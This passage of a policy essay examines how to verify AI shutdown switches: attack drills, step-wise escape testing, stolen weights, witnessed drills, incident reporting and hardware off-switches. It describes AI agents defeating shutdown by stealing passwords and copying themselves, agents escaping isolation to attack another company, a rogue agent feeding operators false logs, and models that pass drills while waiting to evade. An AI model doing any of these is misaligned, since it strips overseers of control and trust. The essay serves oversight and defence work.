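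Testers could also tell a model to try to defeat the switch. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why such attacks can be more informative than passive tests. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive test would need about 4,400 clean trials to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and testers would have to establish the rates for real attacks on shutdown mechanisms.

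An AI agent would probably need several steps to defeat a shutdown switch, such as finding a password, copying its files and starting the copy elsewhere. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be learned from testing each step separately. Suppose an agent tries each of four steps ten times and always fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps within 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that 1% limit for only ten attempts. A company could therefore make escape harder by changing passwords and deleting the agent's stored notes after each failed attempt.

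That calculation assumes that the agent is no more successful at defeating the switch in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot confirm. Drills will not detect a model that can defeat the switch but waits for a better opportunity. The only good defence is to keep the switch where the model cannot access it, and even then people may be wrong about what it can access.

Attack drills are also risky, so a team that asks a capable model to get around its shutdown mechanism needs a second barrier in case the model succeeds. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came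 from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### Copies beyond the switch

A company cannot switch off a model on somebody else's computer. The best argument for having a reliability requirement anyway is that it can cover the company's own copies and make theft less likely.

Authorities may also be able to find a stolen copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, but someone must first identify the hardware it runs on. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

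No shutdown mechanism is sufficient once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on old chips without licences, in any country. A law could restrict future releases, but it could not recall existing copies. A national switch has a similar gap, because it may not stop systems built in other countries. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a national switch in September 2026. Its title quotes a warning about systems built in the United States.

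The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals mainly with hosted systems. Its default definition covers companies that offer a model to others through an online service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. After a shutdown order, the company must preserve the model's weights. Investigators need them, but someone could steal the preserved copy or use it to restart the model.

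### Ways of verifying

The main proposals would give outsiders different kinds of evidence:

| Method | Gives a failure rate? | Main weakness | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed drills | Yes, for the conditions tested | The model or the staff may recognise a drill | Yes |
| Inspection of the design | No | Inspectors may miss a fault | Yes |
| Incident reports | Only if the number of orders is also known | Real orders are rare, and some failures go unnoticed | Yes, if companies must report |
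| Hardware controls | Not alone, but they could supply records | Older chips do not have them | Mostly not |

Of these, only witnessed drills directly measure how often the complete mechanism fails. Eight drills a day would require either a permanent witness or automatic records that an outsider can trust. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that California was considering placing independent verifiers inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Both ideas mainly concern general safety evaluations, but the same people could witness shutdown drills.

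The witness should choose the time of each drill and not rely only on the company's screens. In a scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, a rogue agent gives its operator false logs. The witness could also send requests to the model from outside, look at the cloud provider's records and check whether the machines are using less electricity. It would be hard for a model to fake a fall in power use on a separate meter, though the fall would not show which program had stopped.

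Inspecting the design can reveal problems before the first drill. Inspectors could check whether the model can edit the shutdown software, whether someone with one stolen password could disable both the switch and its backup, and what happens to tasks the model has already scheduled elsewhere. They cannot calculate a failure rate from these checks alone.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method that can reduce testing by mathematically proving part of a program correct and testing the rest. Suppose engineers prove that the shutdown software works in the situations behind 90% of orders. The remaining 10% of orders may then fail up to 1% of the time without exceeding the overall limit of one in 1,000. Showing that they stay within that 1% takes 299 drills without a failure, all from the unproved situations. The result depends on how accurately the engineers have described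 the real system.

Incident reports show what happens in real emergencies, which drills can only imitate. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction or interference with it. But the definition of a reportable incident excludes events during structured testing, so on a plain reading a company would not have to report a failed drill. It is also unclear whether an ordinary bug that left a few instances running would count as interference. To calculate a failure rate, a regulator needs to know about every shutdown order and drill, including the successful ones.

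The bill requires the government to check compliance after each emergency order, through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, so officials would not have to accept the company's word. But each check would show only whether one shutdown had worked, and emergency orders would probably be far too rare to measure a failure rate. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would also not cover the non-public information that companies submit, so independent researchers might never see the results.

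Hardware controls could eventually provide evidence that would be hard for either the model or the company to alter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location and produce trustworthy measurements of how much work they do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of security blocks into each chip, with different designs so that an attacker could not disable them all in the same way.

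*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms and finds that hardware off-switches and remote disablement still need research and development. Physical inspection, power monitoring and control of cloud access are usable now. New chips take years to design and build, and replacing the old ones takes even longer.

Outsiders would also have to trust the chips, which Petrie acknowledges requires a detailed investigation of how a company designs and makes them and installs the secret keys. If every chip accepted the same key, anyone who stole it could keep all of them running, however many security blocks each one had. Requiring several organisations to approve each licence would reduce that risk, but a disagreement or communications failure could then stop useful systems.

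### Would a number help?

Critics could reasonably say that a figure such as 99.9% would create false confidence, because it would describe only what happens after somebody orders a shutdown, and in many cases nobody does. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. This is not a rate of human error, because in some of those incidents nobody could have stopped the system. But if people ordered a shutdown in only one dangerous case out of five, a switch that worked 99.9% of the time would stop the system in just under 20% of all dangerous cases.

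Aviation provides a clearer example of people not using an available stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a study that found they do so only about 3% of the time. An AI company might likewise hesitate to shut down a profitable service on uncertain evidence. Surprise drills could also test for this hesitation if staff had to decide whether to order a shutdown and were timed from the first warning sign. The decision would need a separate time limit because slow decisions and broken switches require different remedies.

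A single figure could also encourage companies to make shutdown easy even when that reduces safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a system may have to hand over critical tasks, such as driving, when it stops. A requirement should therefore also limit accidental shutdowns and specify a safe state for each important use.

The opposite view is that a shutdown mandate without a number cannot be enforced. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act requires a company that receives an order to take certain steps, including confirming that it has complied, "as soon as practicable". The company can face fines of up to $20 million a day, but one that took six hours could argue that it had acted as soon as practicable. The bill also excuses technical defects that companies fix within 30 days of discovering them. On a plain reading, a company whose switch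 failed in an emergency because of a bug might owe nothing if it fixed the bug within that period.

A shutdown requirement can be enforced even if it doesn't set a failure rate. The US rule on backup shutdown equipment for nuclear reactors doesn't set one, but inspectors can check whether the equipment is there. An AI regulator could similarly require a separate backup, a monthly drill and a report of every failure, and a company that skipped a drill would clearly have broken the rule.

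The requirement needs a maximum failure rate if the switch still sometimes fails after the company has done everything on the list. For example, if the maximum is 1%, demonstrated with 95% confidence, the company can have two failures only if it planned and completed at least 628 drills.

The false-confidence problem comes mostly from how people report the number. It would be misleading to say "Our AI can be shut down 99.9% of the time." A witness can check the claim "In 2,995 drills on our own computers, every instance of this version stopped within 60 seconds," but that claim does not cover stolen copies or a model that stops in drills but would not stop in a real emergency.

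A regulator could start with a 10% limit on the failure rate, which would take 29 drills without a failure, or about one a week for seven months. That limit would be far too weak for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but the drills would establish who gives the shutdown order, who observes and what counts as a failure. A company that could not meet the limit would have no basis for claiming 99.9% reliability.
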